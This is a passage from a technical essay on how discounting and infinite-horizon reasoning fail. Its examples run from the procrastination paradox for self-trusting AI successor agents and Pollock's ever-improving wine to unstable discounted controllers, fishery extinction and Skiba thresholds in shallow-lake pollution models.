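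T₁ also proves, for each ordinary day, that nobody presses on that day, because checking the proof that makes that day's agent refrain is a finite computation. So it proves "agent 1 refrains", "agent 2 refrains" and so on, and also "some agent presses". This is not a contradiction, because no finite proof can combine infinitely many separate statements into "every agent refrains". In a model of T₁, a press happens after every ordinary day, but the agents exist only on ordinary days.

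Fallenstein found a series of sound theories by requiring each theory to prove only that the next one is consistent. The nth theory is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom, which states that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, then the next theory is consistent. If set theory is consistent, a computer can confirm the condition for any particular n, so each theory proves the next one consistent. But arithmetic cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, and this keeps Löb's theorem from causing a contradiction.

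Consistency is enough for goals of the form "never do X". Suppose a theory proved that an agent would never do X, and the agent did X on day 50. The theory could also prove that the agent did X, by calculating the first 50 days step by step, so it would contradict itself. A false proof that somebody will eventually press the button doesn't lead to a contradiction in this way, because no finite number of days without a press can refute "eventually". Fallenstein's agents can therefore trust their successors not to destroy the world (his example), but they can't trust them to press the button. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a similar dilemma for agents that are part of their own environment. Simple approaches either let the agent put off an important task forever or fail to justify even safe changes to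 itself.

### A wine that improves every day

The button problem has many optimal policies, since a press on any day earns the full utility of 1, but some other problems have none. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a wine that gets better every day. Whichever day the owner picks to drink it, the next day would be better, and never drinking it is worst of all. Blackwell's theorem does not apply, because the wine is different each day, which gives the problem infinitely many states.

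If the wine's quality has an upper limit, the owner can come close to it. A wine worth 1 − 1/2ᵗ on day t is within 0.1% of its limit by day 10. Without a limit, no day is even close to best. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) discuss the same difficulty for someone who may choose any finite lifespan. They conclude that we can only rank the choices: two years is better than one, three is better than two, and so on.

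They also describe a case with losses along the way. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of that day, and of every day after it, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Each exchange looks favourable, so the man accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell.

The problem also arises when outcomes depend on chance. In a game from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent starts with $2 and can either quit with its winnings or flip a coin. Heads multiplies the winnings by a fixed factor greater than 2. Tails on the kth flip ends the game, wipes out the winnings and costs the agent k dollars. If the factor is 3, flipping once more and then quitting is always better on average than quitting now. At the first flip, for instance, flipping is worth $2.50 on average,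 while quitting is worth $2. But an agent that always flips will eventually get tails with probability one, and it pays $2 on average.

### Discounting as a repair

Suppose the wine is worth t on day t and the owner discounts with γ = 0.9. On day t, waiting another day is better if 0.9(t + 1) > t, which is true up to day 8. Days 9 and 10 tie for best. In general, the best days are 1/(1−γ) and the day before, so the owner drinks the wine when its age in days is about equal to the owner's effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the owner drinks it on day 99 or 100.

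If the wine instead gains 20% a day, each day of waiting multiplies its discounted value by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the agent never drinks.

| Day | Discounted value, wine worth t | Discounted value, wine gaining 20% a day from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 2.95 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 3.49 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 2.16 |
| 20 | 2.43 | 4.66 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 46.9 |

Lowering the discount factor doesn't make the agent wait a sensible length of time either. If γ is below 5/6 (about 0.833), the agent drinks the fast-improving wine immediately, and no constant γ makes it prefer to wait ten days and then drink. Discounting guarantees a best day to drink only if the discounted value of waiting eventually falls towards zero.

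Almost any discounting is enough to make agent 1 press the button. If a press t days ahead is worth γᵗ, then even with γ = 0.999, a proof that a later agent will press guarantees a value of at most 0.999, while pressing now is worth 1.

At γ = 1, an ordinary planner can fail in the same way as the agents in the line, without doing any logic. Pressing earns 1, and waiting is also worth 1 because the agent can still press later. A planner that breaks this tie in favour of waiting never presses, even though all its values are correct. The values measure what the agent could still achieve, which at γ = 1 stays the same however long it waits.

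Discounting has a drawback. In an online discussion of the paradox, one researcher asked whether there is any length of time t such that a wonderful civilization that lasts t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever. For an agent with γ = 0.999, the answer is yes, since the first 4,603 steps hold 99% of the weight. If the designer disagrees, the agent presses the button only because the designer gave it the wrong goal.

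### Deadlines and ordered successors

A deadline supplies the missing base case. If only presses up to day 1,000 count, agent 1,000 has to press and all the others can refrain. But the outcome then depends on one agent. If agent 1,000 has a 1% chance of breaking down, the whole line has a 1% chance of failure, although the other 999 agents could have pressed without losing anything. For the wine, the choice of deadline is also arbitrary. Day 1,001 would have been better than day 1,000, so an agent that looks for the best deadline before acting keeps postponing.

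A more flexible repair is to give the successors a *well-founded* order, one in which every descending chain ends. For example, each agent could carry a whole number that must be lower than its predecessor's. An agent with the number 50 can have at most 50 successors, and an agent with the number 0 has to press the button. The designer does not need to fix the length of the line, because the first agent can give its successor any number it likes. But the line still has to end, so this repair gives up the unlimited series of trusted successors that researchers originally wanted.

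### Commitment in advance

Arntzenius and colleagues use a story about Eve to examine commitment. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end within an hour. Eve wants as much apple as possible, but above all she wants to stay in the Garden, and God will expel her if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking any given piece is better than refusing it. If she believes that her present choice does not influence her later ones, she takes every piece and is expelled.

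If Eve can bind herself irrevocably, she can commit to stopping after the first million pieces. Committing to a larger number would be better, so there is no best commitment, but any of them keeps her in the Garden. A plan she can revise won't keep her there, because after a million pieces it is still better to take one more. The binding must also be extremely reliable. If Eve has an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece by mistake, she will take infinitely many with probability one. In the button case, the same kind of mistake helps. If each agent has a one in ten million chance of pressing by accident, somebody will press with probability one, after ten million days on average.

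In a case closer to the button, Fred says "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent, and he says "0" every time. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if Fred could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1", he was irrational not to do so. If he could not, none of his decisions was irrational, and he lost only because he could not bind himself. This defence relies on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects that principle and argues that it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory.

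A designer doesn't have to settle the question of blame, because both sides accept that following the standard rule without commitment leads to disaster in these cases. It therefore makes sense to build in the commitment. For the button, the commitment is simply that agent 1 presses it, which has no downside.

### Replacing proof with probability

A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. It lets agents reason about one another without being blocked by Löb's theorem, but it does not make them press the button.

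Suppose each agent must press if the oracle gives a later press a probability below 1, and may press or not if the probability is 1. If the probability of a press on day 5 or later were below 1, the probability of a press on day 6 or later would be too. Agent 5 would then have to press, which would make the first probability 1. The oracle must therefore give probability 1 on every day. But then no agent has to press, and the oracle's answers remain consistent even if none does, because each day's answer can be justified by the next day's, again without a base case.

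In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead study agents that maximize expected utility. They sketch proofs that, under certain assumptions, such an agent has no reason to modify its later self. One proof assumes that the agent's decisions are free of coordination problems, which they find unsatisfying because most of the result comes from that assumption. These results concern whether an agent would want to change its later decisions, and an agent that doesn't want to change them may still never press the button.

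### Whether infinite cases matter

One objection is that no real line of agents is endless. In the online discussion, one participant doubted that a situation where every agent leaves the button to the next could happen in real life. He added that many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems, so it seemed unreasonable to demand correct answers there.

The reply was that the button tests a way of reasoning that designers would like to use. They want an AI system to build successors it can trust, through any number of generations. The theorem shows that if every theory in an infinite series proves the next one sound, all of them also prove falsehoods. A simpler reply, which the participants also discussed, was that people see at once that somebody has to press the button, so a formal system that misses this has left out part of human reasoning. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI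 #2)*, which introduces Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on trusted successors, concedes that nobody can be certain that solutions to such formal problems would carry over to realistic AI systems, but argues that research has to start somewhere.

The reply is a convincing criticism of those proof systems, but it does not show that anybody will build an AI that relies on them. The planner with γ = 1 is better evidence that the problem can arise in practice. It needs only one state, two actions and no deadline, and if somebody switches it off after a year of waiting, it has received no reward. It is also easy to fix by adding a penalty of 0.001 for each day of waiting. Waiting a day and then pressing is then worth 0.999, so the tie disappears and the planner presses on the first day.

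## A controller that discounting makes unstable

In the route and button examples, the agent was rewarded only at the end. Control engineers usually penalize the agent at every step for its distance from the target, which gives it a reason to get there quickly and stay. But if such an agent discounts too steeply, its optimal policy can drive the system away from the target forever.

### An error that doubles at every step

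Zanon, Gros and Palladino (2021), in *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC*, work through a very simple case. The state is a single number x, the error, and the target is x = 0. At each step the agent chooses a push u, which changes the error to

x′ = 2x + u.

The loss at each step is x² + u², which penalizes both the error x and the effort u. If the agent makes no effort, the error doubles at every step.

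The optimal policy is a push proportional to the error, u = −kx, which multiplies the error by m = 2 − k at every step. The error shrinks to zero only if m is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 1 and 3.

After t steps, an error that started at x has become mᵗx. That step costs (1 + k²)m²ᵗx² and has weight γᵗ, so each term of the discounted sum is γm² times the one before. The total is

(1 + k²)x² / (1 − γm²),

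which is finite whenever γm² is below 1. This allows m to be larger than 1.

Let P be the lowest possible total for x = 1. It satisfies γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0, and the best multiplier is m = 2/(1 + γP). The error therefore shrinks only if γP is above 1. Setting γP = 1 in the equation gives P = 3 and γ = 1/3, so the optimal controller reaches the target only if γ is above 1/3.

| γ | Multiplier m | γm² | Discounted cost from x = 1 | Error after 10 steps |
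|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.30 | 1.53 | 246 |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 2.24 | 25 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 3.56 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 4.16 | 0.0002 |

At γ = 0.2 the agent could stop the error from growing with k = 1, but it uses k = 0.62 because that takes less effort. After ten steps the error is 25 and the cost of the step is about 890. Discounting multiplies that cost by 0.2¹⁰, about one ten-millionth, so the step adds only 0.00009 to the total.

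We can see why the controller is unstable by multiplying the error at step t by γ^(t/2), which turns the discounted cost of the original system into the undiscounted cost of a new system, x̂′ = √γ(2x̂ + û). De Brusse and colleagues point out that the optimal value function is a Lyapunov function for this rescaled system, but not necessarily for the original one. At γ = 0.2, 2√γ is about 0.894, so the agent is solving a problem in which the error shrinks by about 11% a step even without a push.

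As with the machine that stays out of adjustment, value iteration converges (here to P = 2.24) although the world does not.

### When more patience makes things worse

The two-dimensional example of de Brusse and colleagues, which is unstable only for γ between 0.02 and 0.12, has a state with two parts, and a single push affects both:

x₁′ = −0.97x₁ + 2u

x₂′ = 3.88x₁ + 0.97x₂ − u

The loss at each step is 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u², where u is the push. With no push, x₁ shrinks by 3% a step, and x₂ eventually shrinks to zero too. An agent with γ = 0 never pushes, because a push adds to the current loss and helps only later, but it still reaches the target.

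Solving the problem at γ = 0.1 gives a push of about 0.208x₁ + 0.014x₂. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the push of 0.014 lowers x₂ at the next step from 0.970 to 0.956, but it also moves x₁ from 0 to 0.028. One step later, x₁ has added about 0.10 to x₂, which is now 1.017, compared with 0.941 if the agent had not pushed at either step. The push reduces the error at the first step, but most of the harm comes at the second, which has only a tenth of the weight. Under this policy the error eventually grows by about 2% a step.

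Above γ = 0.12, the agent gives the later harm enough weight to change its policy, and below 0.02, its pushes are too weak to make the system unstable. A designer who sees the system converge at γ = 0.01 and raises γ to 0.1 for safety will make it unstable. This cannot happen with the doubling error, which keeps growing unless the agent makes an effort to stop it.

### Proving convergence from the value function

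If a system is linear and the designer knows its equations, they can determine whether it converges by calculating its multipliers (the eigenvalues of a matrix). For nonlinear systems, and for agents that learn a value function from data, the value function is a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so the designer only has to show that it falls as the system runs.

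*Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher, 2015) gives a continuous-time condition under which an agent that minimizes discounted cost still converges to its target. The agent incurs a cost g per unit of time, and a cost at time t has weight e^(−Ct), where C is the discount rate. V is the lowest total discounted cost from the current state.

1. On an optimal path, V now equals the discounted cost over the next stretch of time plus e^(−Ct) times V at its end.
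2. Taking the derivative with respect to time gives dV/dt = CV − g.
3. Suppose that KV ≤ g in every state and for every action, where K is a constant larger than C. Then dV/dt ≤ −(K − C)V.
4. V therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−(K−C)t).

The equation in step 2 also describes a loan with balance V, interest rate C and repayments g. If interest is 5% a year and the borrower always repays at least 8% of the balance a year, the balance falls by at least 3% a year. If the borrower repays less than the interest, the balance grows every year. For a falling V to bring the state to the target, V must also be bounded below by a function that grows with the distance from the target.

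A designer can sometimes check the condition without solving the optimization problem. Suppose the cost is the squared distance from the target and effort is free. If some policy, optimal or not, keeps the distance at time t below Me^(−δt) times the starting distance, then Gaitsgory and colleagues show that any discount rate C below 2δ/(M² − 1) is low enough. M allows for the state first moving away from the target. If it never has to, M can be 1 and any discount rate will do. With δ = 0.1, the limit on C is 0.025 for M = 3 and about 0.002 for M = 10, so the effective horizon, 1/C, must exceed 40 and about 495 units of time, respectively. A route that begins with a large detour therefore needs a much lower discount rate, unless a better route exists.

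These limits are often stricter than necessary. Gaitsgory and colleagues tested a controller on the Lotka–Volterra model, in which the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall in endless cycles without intervention. The controller removed predators to bring both populations to a chosen equilibrium. It succeeded at all four discount rates they tried, from 0.1 to 1, although their theory guaranteed success only when C was "sufficiently small" and gave no easy way to calculate the limit.

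### Tests that reject good controllers

*Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) gives the corresponding condition for discrete time steps. For some constant c below 1/(1−γ), V must be at most c times the cost of the current step, whatever the action. Incurring the same cost at every step forever gives a discounted total of 1/(1−γ) times that cost, so the condition roughly requires that going to the target have a lower discounted total than staying put. For the machine that needs repair, this gives the exact threshold of 11/12.

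For the doubling error, the same condition requires P < 1/(1−γ), which holds only for γ above 3/4, although the controller works for any γ above 1/3. This condition is too strict because it compares V with the cost of not pushing, which is the lowest-cost action. If we instead use the cost of the action the controller actually takes, the condition becomes P < (1 + k²)/(1−γ), which holds for every γ above 1/3.

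With more than one variable, even the improved test can be too strict. In a two-variable example by Gaitsgory and colleagues, the first test certifies convergence for γ above 0.846 and the improved one for γ above about 0.334, but the system converges for γ above about 0.311. At γ = 0.334, V rises at the next step from some states even though the error eventually dies out, so V is a poor measure of progress. *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2021) gives a different Lyapunov function that proves convergence for γ down to 0.3109. A test that covers several steps ahead can also help.

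The gap is much larger in the example that is unstable only between 0.02 and 0.12. de Brusse and colleagues compare three tests:

| Test | Values of γ it certifies |
|---|---|
| V falls at every step | 0.97 to 1 |
| New sufficient condition | 0.30 to 1 |
| Exact condition | below 0.02, and above 0.12 |

The proof of the new condition supposes that the system has a multiplier of size 1 or more and derives a contradiction, so the condition does not require V to fall. The exact condition adds to V a correction that may be negative in some directions, and requires the corrected function to fall. A suitable correction exists exactly when the system converges, because every convergent linear system has some quadratic Lyapunov function. A designer who used only the first test would set γ to at least 0.97, when 0.13 is enough.

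### Stopping short of the target

In some problems the optimal agent moves toward the target but stops before reaching it. Suppose an error stays the same until the agent corrects it. Moving the state by a distance d incurs a penalty of d, and each step after that incurs a penalty equal to the square of the remaining error. Leaving an error r in place forever gives a total discounted penalty of r²/(1−γ). Reducing r slightly lowers that total by 2r/(1−γ) per unit of distance and adds a movement penalty of 1 per unit, so the agent stops at r = (1−γ)/2, where the two are equal. The remaining error is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

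The condition holds outside this distance but fails inside it, where staying put is optimal and V therefore equals 1/(1−γ) times the cost of the current step. A theorem by Gaitsgory and colleagues covers this case. If the condition holds everywhere except very close to the target, where V is also small, the controller achieves practical stability, meaning that it brings the state into a neighbourhood of the target and keeps it there.

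When the penalty on effort is quadratic, as with the doubling error, small corrections incur very little penalty. The agent therefore has no reason to leave a small error in place, and the controller either converges exactly or doesn't converge at all.

Postoyan, Buşoniu and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of infinite-horizon optimal control with discounted cost*, prove a stability result for nonlinear systems. Under conditions that make the undiscounted controller converge from every starting state, the discounted one is semiglobally and practically stable. For any bounded region of starting states and any tolerance the designer chooses, there is a discount factor γ below 1 with which the controller will bring the system from that region to within that tolerance of the target. A larger region or a smaller tolerance may require a higher γ, so the theorem does not provide one discount factor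 that works for every starting state.

Computation can also leave an error, because a numerical method finds only an approximately optimal control, and its inaccuracy can push V up a little. This hardly matters far from the target, where V falls quickly. Close to the target, the fall becomes as small as the inaccuracy, and V stops falling at a level proportional to the smallest error the method can achieve. Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher saw no such effect in their predator-prey example.

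### When the cost does not mention the target

Engineers call a cost *economic* if it measures something like profit or energy use instead of distance from a target. The agent may still settle in one state, but the designer has not chosen that state directly. Designers can use *dissipativity* to find out whether the agent settles and where.

The designer looks for a *storage function* λ, which assigns a stored amount to each state, such that the adjusted cost

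L(x, u) + λ(x) − γλ(x′)

is zero at one resting state and positive everywhere away from it. Here L is the original cost, shifted so that it is zero at the resting state. Over an endless run, the discounted λ terms cancel except for λ at the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The adjustment therefore leaves the optimal policy as it was, but turns the economic problem into one with a target.

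In an example from Gaitsgory and colleagues, the error x again doubles at every step if the agent does nothing, but the cost is u², which does not penalize the error. The agent pushes only because x must stay between −1 and 1, so an error now requires effort later. The storage function λ(x) = −1.5x² adds this later effort to the cost of each step. The optimal controller multiplies the error by 1/(2γ) at each step, so the error converges to zero for every γ above 0.5.

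This discounted form of dissipativity doesn't guarantee convergence. In this example the adjusted cost is positive for every γ above 0.4, but the error still grows under the controller when γ is between 0.4 and 0.5. The original cost, x² + u², is positive away from the target at every γ without any adjustment, yet the optimal controller diverges at γ = 0.2.

Zanon and Gros therefore add a second condition. For an optimal action, V(x) = L(x, u) + γV(x′), which we can rewrite as

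V(x) = [L(x, u) − (1−γ)V(x′)] + V(x′).

If the system converges, an agent that discounts L thus behaves like an undiscounted agent whose cost is the expression in brackets. Zanon and Gros require this new cost to satisfy the undiscounted dissipativity condition as well. They prove that the two conditions together guarantee convergence to the resting state. The second condition contains the value function V, so the designer has to know or estimate V before checking it.

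The expression in brackets also determines where the agent settles, because the resting state is the one with the lowest new cost. Since that cost depends on γ, the resting state can move when γ changes. Zanon and Gros illustrate this with

x′ = 0.96x + 0.01u(1 − x) and L = −1.5u + 2ux + 0.1(u − 4)².

We can think of u as production and x as wear on a machine. Production earns money but adds to the wear, and wear makes production more expensive. Their controller converges at every discount factor, and we can find the resting state from the equations:

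| γ | Wear at rest, x | Production at rest, u | Profit per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.585 | 5.65 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.579 | 5.50 | 1.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.550 | 4.90 | 1.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.510 | 4.17 | 1.995 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 4.00 | 2 |

An impatient agent produces more and accepts more wear, so it settles where it earns less per step. A designer who wanted wear of 0.5 would see a perfectly stable system that rests in the wrong place. A proof of convergence is therefore useful only if it also identifies the resting state. (Some systems have several resting states, and the starting point then matters too.)

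Gaitsgory and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of a chemical reactor whose controller maximizes the output of one substance. With γ = 0.999 the reactor settled very close to the best operating point, but with γ = 0.9 and 0.8 it settled at a visibly different point. The controller acted about every 12 seconds, so γ = 0.9 gave it an effective horizon of only about two minutes.

### Raising the discount factor

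The simplest remedy is to raise γ. For linear systems with a quadratic cost that penalizes every error, a γ close enough to 1 always gives a stable controller. De Brusse and colleagues describe increasing γ step by step as a common technique. In *Asymptotically Stable Control Problems by Infinite Horizon Optimal Control with Negative Discounting*, Nakamura (2020) goes further and gives later costs more weight than earlier ones, expecting this to strengthen the pull towards the target.

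One might object that designers rarely use discount factors as low as 0.2 or 0.1, so the instability is only a curiosity. But the threshold of 1/3 is low because the error in that example doubles at every step. Suppose instead that the error grows by a factor a without a push, and that effort costs ru². The same calculation puts the threshold at

γ = r(a − 1) / (1 + ar(a − 1)).

The threshold on γ for stability is 1/3 when a = 2 and r = 1, and 0.98 when a = 1.01 and r = 10,000. In both cases, the effort needed to hold the error constant adds as much to the loss as the error itself, so the second system is much like the first but with smaller time steps. At γ = 0.95, a common choice, the second system's optimal controller lets the error grow by about 0.7% a step. At 0.99, the error shrinks by about 0.6% a step. Stability depends on how the effective horizon compares with the time the error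 takes to grow without control, so a designer who shortens the time step has to raise γ as well.

A designer may also keep γ low because a low value is inherent in the problem, or because a learning agent can then work with less data.

### Allowing only stable controllers

If γ has to stay low, the designer can look for the policy with the lowest cost among those that make the system converge. Zanon and colleagues do this for the doubling error, where k must lie strictly between 1 and 3. For γ below 1/3, the cost keeps falling as k approaches 1, but at k = 1 the error stays constant instead of shrinking. There is therefore no lowest-cost stable controller, and the designer has to choose a safety margin that keeps k above 1.

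The further γ is below the threshold, the more k = 1 raises the discounted cost above that of the optimal controller. The increase is about 0.6% at γ = 0.3, 12% at γ = 0.2 and 45% at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0.2, a controller with k = 1.1 shrinks the error by 10% a step and has a discounted cost 18% above the optimum. These percentages use the agent's own discount weights. Without discounting, k = 1.1 has a total cost of 11.6 from x = 1, while the controller that is optimal at γ = 0.2 has an infinite total cost.

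For more complicated systems, Zanon and colleagues use *model predictive control*, a method that plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. The designer can require each plan to end in a region from which a known backup controller can safely reach the target. Under standard conditions, this requirement guarantees stability, and a learning algorithm can then adjust the planner's cost function and model to improve performance. The result is the optimal policy if that policy is stable, and otherwise the best stable policy the planner can represent. The basic guarantee assumes that the planner's model is exact, though more cautious versions allow for bounded errors.

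de Brusse and colleagues offer two methods for linear systems. One looks for a stable controller as close as possible to the optimal one, and the other minimizes an upper limit on the cost from a given starting state. In their example, the first method never raised the cost by more than 0.1%, while the second raised it by up to 30%. Stability was so cheap there because the optimal controller was only slightly unstable, and a small change was enough to correct it.

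They also modify *policy iteration*, which repeatedly calculates the cost of the current policy and then improves the policy. Their version starts from a stable controller and moves only part of the way towards each improvement, stopping before the system becomes unstable. The cost never rises from one round to the next, so the designer can stop the algorithm at any time and still have a stable controller. At γ = 0.1 it came close to the optimal cost in about 40 rounds, but a small gap remained however long it ran, because the optimal controller is unstable.

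## A fishery and a lake with two resting states

For the chemical reactor and the machine that wears out, a lower discount factor changed the system's resting state. In a fishery, it can make extinction the resting state. Other natural systems have two resting states, and which one an optimal planner reaches depends on the starting point as well as the discount factor.

### Selling the fish and banking the money

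In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, Clark (1973) studied when an owner who wants only profit would wipe out a species. Swanson (1994) wrote in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* that Clark's work provided the framework for most later analysis.

Suppose a single owner controls a stock of x tonnes of fish, which grows by

G(x) = rx(1 − x/K)

tonnes a year. Here r is the growth rate of a small stock, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the water can support. The price of fish is fixed, and catching them costs nothing. The owner discounts at the interest rate δ. A rate of 3% a year corresponds to a discount factor γ of about 0.97.

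The owner can sell one more tonne or leave it in the water. If it stays, annual growth changes by G′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K), and the owner can catch that extra growth every year. If the owner sells it, the money earns interest at the rate δ. The stock is at its best resting level when the two returns are equal, which gives

x = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

With an intrinsic growth rate r of 5%, the resting stock is half the carrying capacity K when the discount rate δ is zero, a fifth of K when δ is 3%, and zero when δ is 5% or more.

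If the carrying capacity K is 100,000 tonnes, a stock of 50,000 tonnes gives the largest sustainable catch, 1,250 tonnes a year. At a discount rate δ of 3%, the owner sells 30,000 tonnes of that stock. The annual catch falls by 450 tonnes, but the interest on the sale is worth 900 tonnes a year. At δ = 5%, even the last few fish multiply no faster than money in the bank grows, so the owner sells them all. Clark applied this reasoning to blue whales, whose population grows slowly compared with other investments.

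Catching the last fish is usually expensive, however. Suppose the cost per tonne is inversely proportional to the stock and equals the price when the stock is down to a tenth of K. Leaving a tonne in the water then has a second benefit, because it makes all later catches cheaper. If c(x) is the cost per tonne and p the price, the condition for rest becomes

G′(x) − c′(x)G(x)/(p − c(x)) = δ.

The new term is the annual saving divided by the profit from selling one tonne now.

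| δ | Resting stock without costs | Resting stock with costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 K | 0.55 K |
| 3% | 0.20 K | 0.34 K |
| 5% | 0 | 0.25 K |
| 10% | 0 | 0.16 K |
| 20% | 0 | 0.13 K |

No discount rate brings the stock below 0.10 K, where fishing stops being profitable. This protection depends on costs rising as the fish become scarce, so a species that stays cheap to catch lacks it. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, makes a similar point about an earlier result that extinction can be socially optimal for a species that grows slowly enough. He shows that the result depends on special assumptions about harvesting, and that under a more standard assumption even a very slow-growing species should survive.

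In these examples the starting stock makes no difference, because the owner sells any surplus at once or waits for the stock to recover. It does matter when the benefit is not proportional to the catch. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, by Cropper and colleagues, shows that in this case, if the interest rate is above the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only from small starting stocks. Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* adds a minimum viable stock, below which the species dies out by itself. Extinction is then optimal from a small enough starting stock whatever the discount rate, because a stock just above the minimum hardly grows and the owner would have to wait a very long time for it to recover.

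### A lake that stays polluted

Economists have studied dependence on the starting point most closely in shallow lakes. Wagener (2013), in *Shallow lake economics run deep*, describes the ecology. Rain washes phosphorus from fertilizer into the lake, where it feeds algae. The algae block the light, and the large water plants die. With no plants to hold the sediment in place, the water becomes even cloudier. Reducing the fertilizer may not be enough to bring the plants back.

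The standard model, which Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, analyse, reduces all this to one equation for the amount of phosphorus x:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(x² + 1).

The planner chooses the loading a, the inflow of phosphorus from farms. The lake loses phosphorus at the rate b, and the last term represents the feedback, which is weak in a clear lake and levels off in a cloudy one. (Time and phosphorus are in rescaled units.)

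With b = 0.6 and a constant loading of 0.1, the lake settles at x = 0.33 or x = 1, depending on where it starts. If the loading rises above 0.1021, a clear lake turns cloudy, and it doesn't clear again until the loading falls below 0.0898.

The planner maximizes the total discounted welfare

∫ e^(−δt) [ln a(t) − c x(t)²] dt,

where ln a is the benefit to farmers, cx² is the harm to everyone who uses the lake, and c is the weight of that harm. At a resting point, the benefit of slightly more loading must equal the discounted harm it does:

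1/a = 2cx / (δ + b − 2x/(x² + 1)²).

The denominator combines the discount rate with the rate at which a little extra phosphorus disappears.

### The threshold between the two routes

Wagener's computation uses b = 0.55, c = 0.5 and δ = 0.03. The clear resting state has x ≈ 0.35 and the polluted one has x ≈ 1.76. Welfare per unit of time is higher in the clear state, at about −2.5, than in the polluted one, at about −3.1. Yet the planner steers towards the clear state only if x starts below about 0.85.

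From a starting level of 0.85, both routes give the same total discounted welfare. Economists call such a level a *Skiba point*, after A. K. Skiba, who described one in a growth model in 1978. On the clear route, the planner cuts the loading to about 0.02 and gradually raises it to 0.083. The lake's level takes about 18 units of time just to fall to 0.40, while the planner's effective horizon, 1/δ, is about 33. On the polluted route, the farmers' loading starts at about 0.15 and eventually reaches 0.21.

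Mäler and colleagues prove that there is only one such point. In Wagener's example, both routes are available from any start between 0.58 and 1.21. The clear route is better at the lower end of this range, and the polluted route is better at the upper end. Along either route, one extra unit of phosphorus at the start reduces total welfare by 1/a. Since a is smaller on the clear route, welfare falls faster on that route as the starting level rises, so the two welfare curves cross exactly once. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (2023) notes that the planner's best attainable welfare has a kink at the crossing.

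A higher discount rate lowers the threshold. At the old threshold, the polluted route gives more welfare early on and the clear route gives more later, so extra discounting breaks the tie in favour of pollution. Solving Wagener's equations numerically for other rates gives these results:

| δ | Clear resting point | Polluted resting point | Where the optimal planner ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 1.72 | clear, from every start |
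| 0.03 | 0.35 | 1.76 | clear if x starts below 0.85 |
| 0.06 | 0.38 | 1.81 | clear if x starts below about 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 1.86 | polluted, from every start |
| 0.15 | none | 1.93 | polluted, from every start |

At δ = 0.10 the clear resting point still satisfies the condition for rest, but a planner who starts there does better by polluting the lake. Above about δ = 0.139 the clear resting point no longer exists. Mohammadian Moghayer and Wagener (2009), in *Genesis of indifference thresholds in discrete time optimal control problems*, prove that in a class of similar models this change happens when the threshold moves until it reaches one of the resting states, at a critical parameter value. At that value, optimal paths that start on one side of the state still lead to it, but those that start on the other side lead away. Beyond that value, the state attracts no optimal path.

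In some cases the boundary is an unstable resting state instead of a Skiba point. Wagener finds that this typically happens at high discount rates. A planner who starts near such a boundary keeps the lake almost unchanged for a long time before moving it one way or the other.

The threshold can arise without the logarithm, which makes a loading of zero infinitely bad and so heavily penalizes cleaning up. Bayón, Fortuny Ayuso and colleagues (2023), in *New Economic Model of Eutrophication of Shallow Lakes*, replace ln a with k − e^(−a), which stays finite at zero loading, and still find Skiba points. The model also simplifies the lake by treating the mud on its bed as fixed. Grass, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2015), in *Optimal Management of Ecosystem Services with Pollution Traps*, calculate that using the simple model's loadings in a fuller model reduces welfare only slightly.

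The weight on the lake matters as much as the discount rate. With b = 0.6, c = 1 and δ = 0.03, Mäler and colleagues find that a single planner brings the lake to 0.353 from any starting point. If two communities share the lake and each commits to the loading plan that is best for itself, the result is the same as for one planner with c = 0.5, and the lake settles at 0.393 or 1.584, depending on where it starts. *Bifurcations of optimal vector fields in the shallow lake model* (Kiseleva and Wagener, 2010) shows that when the discount rate is high, a proportional increase in the weight on the lake roughly offsets a further increase in the rate.

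### When every start leads to the same place

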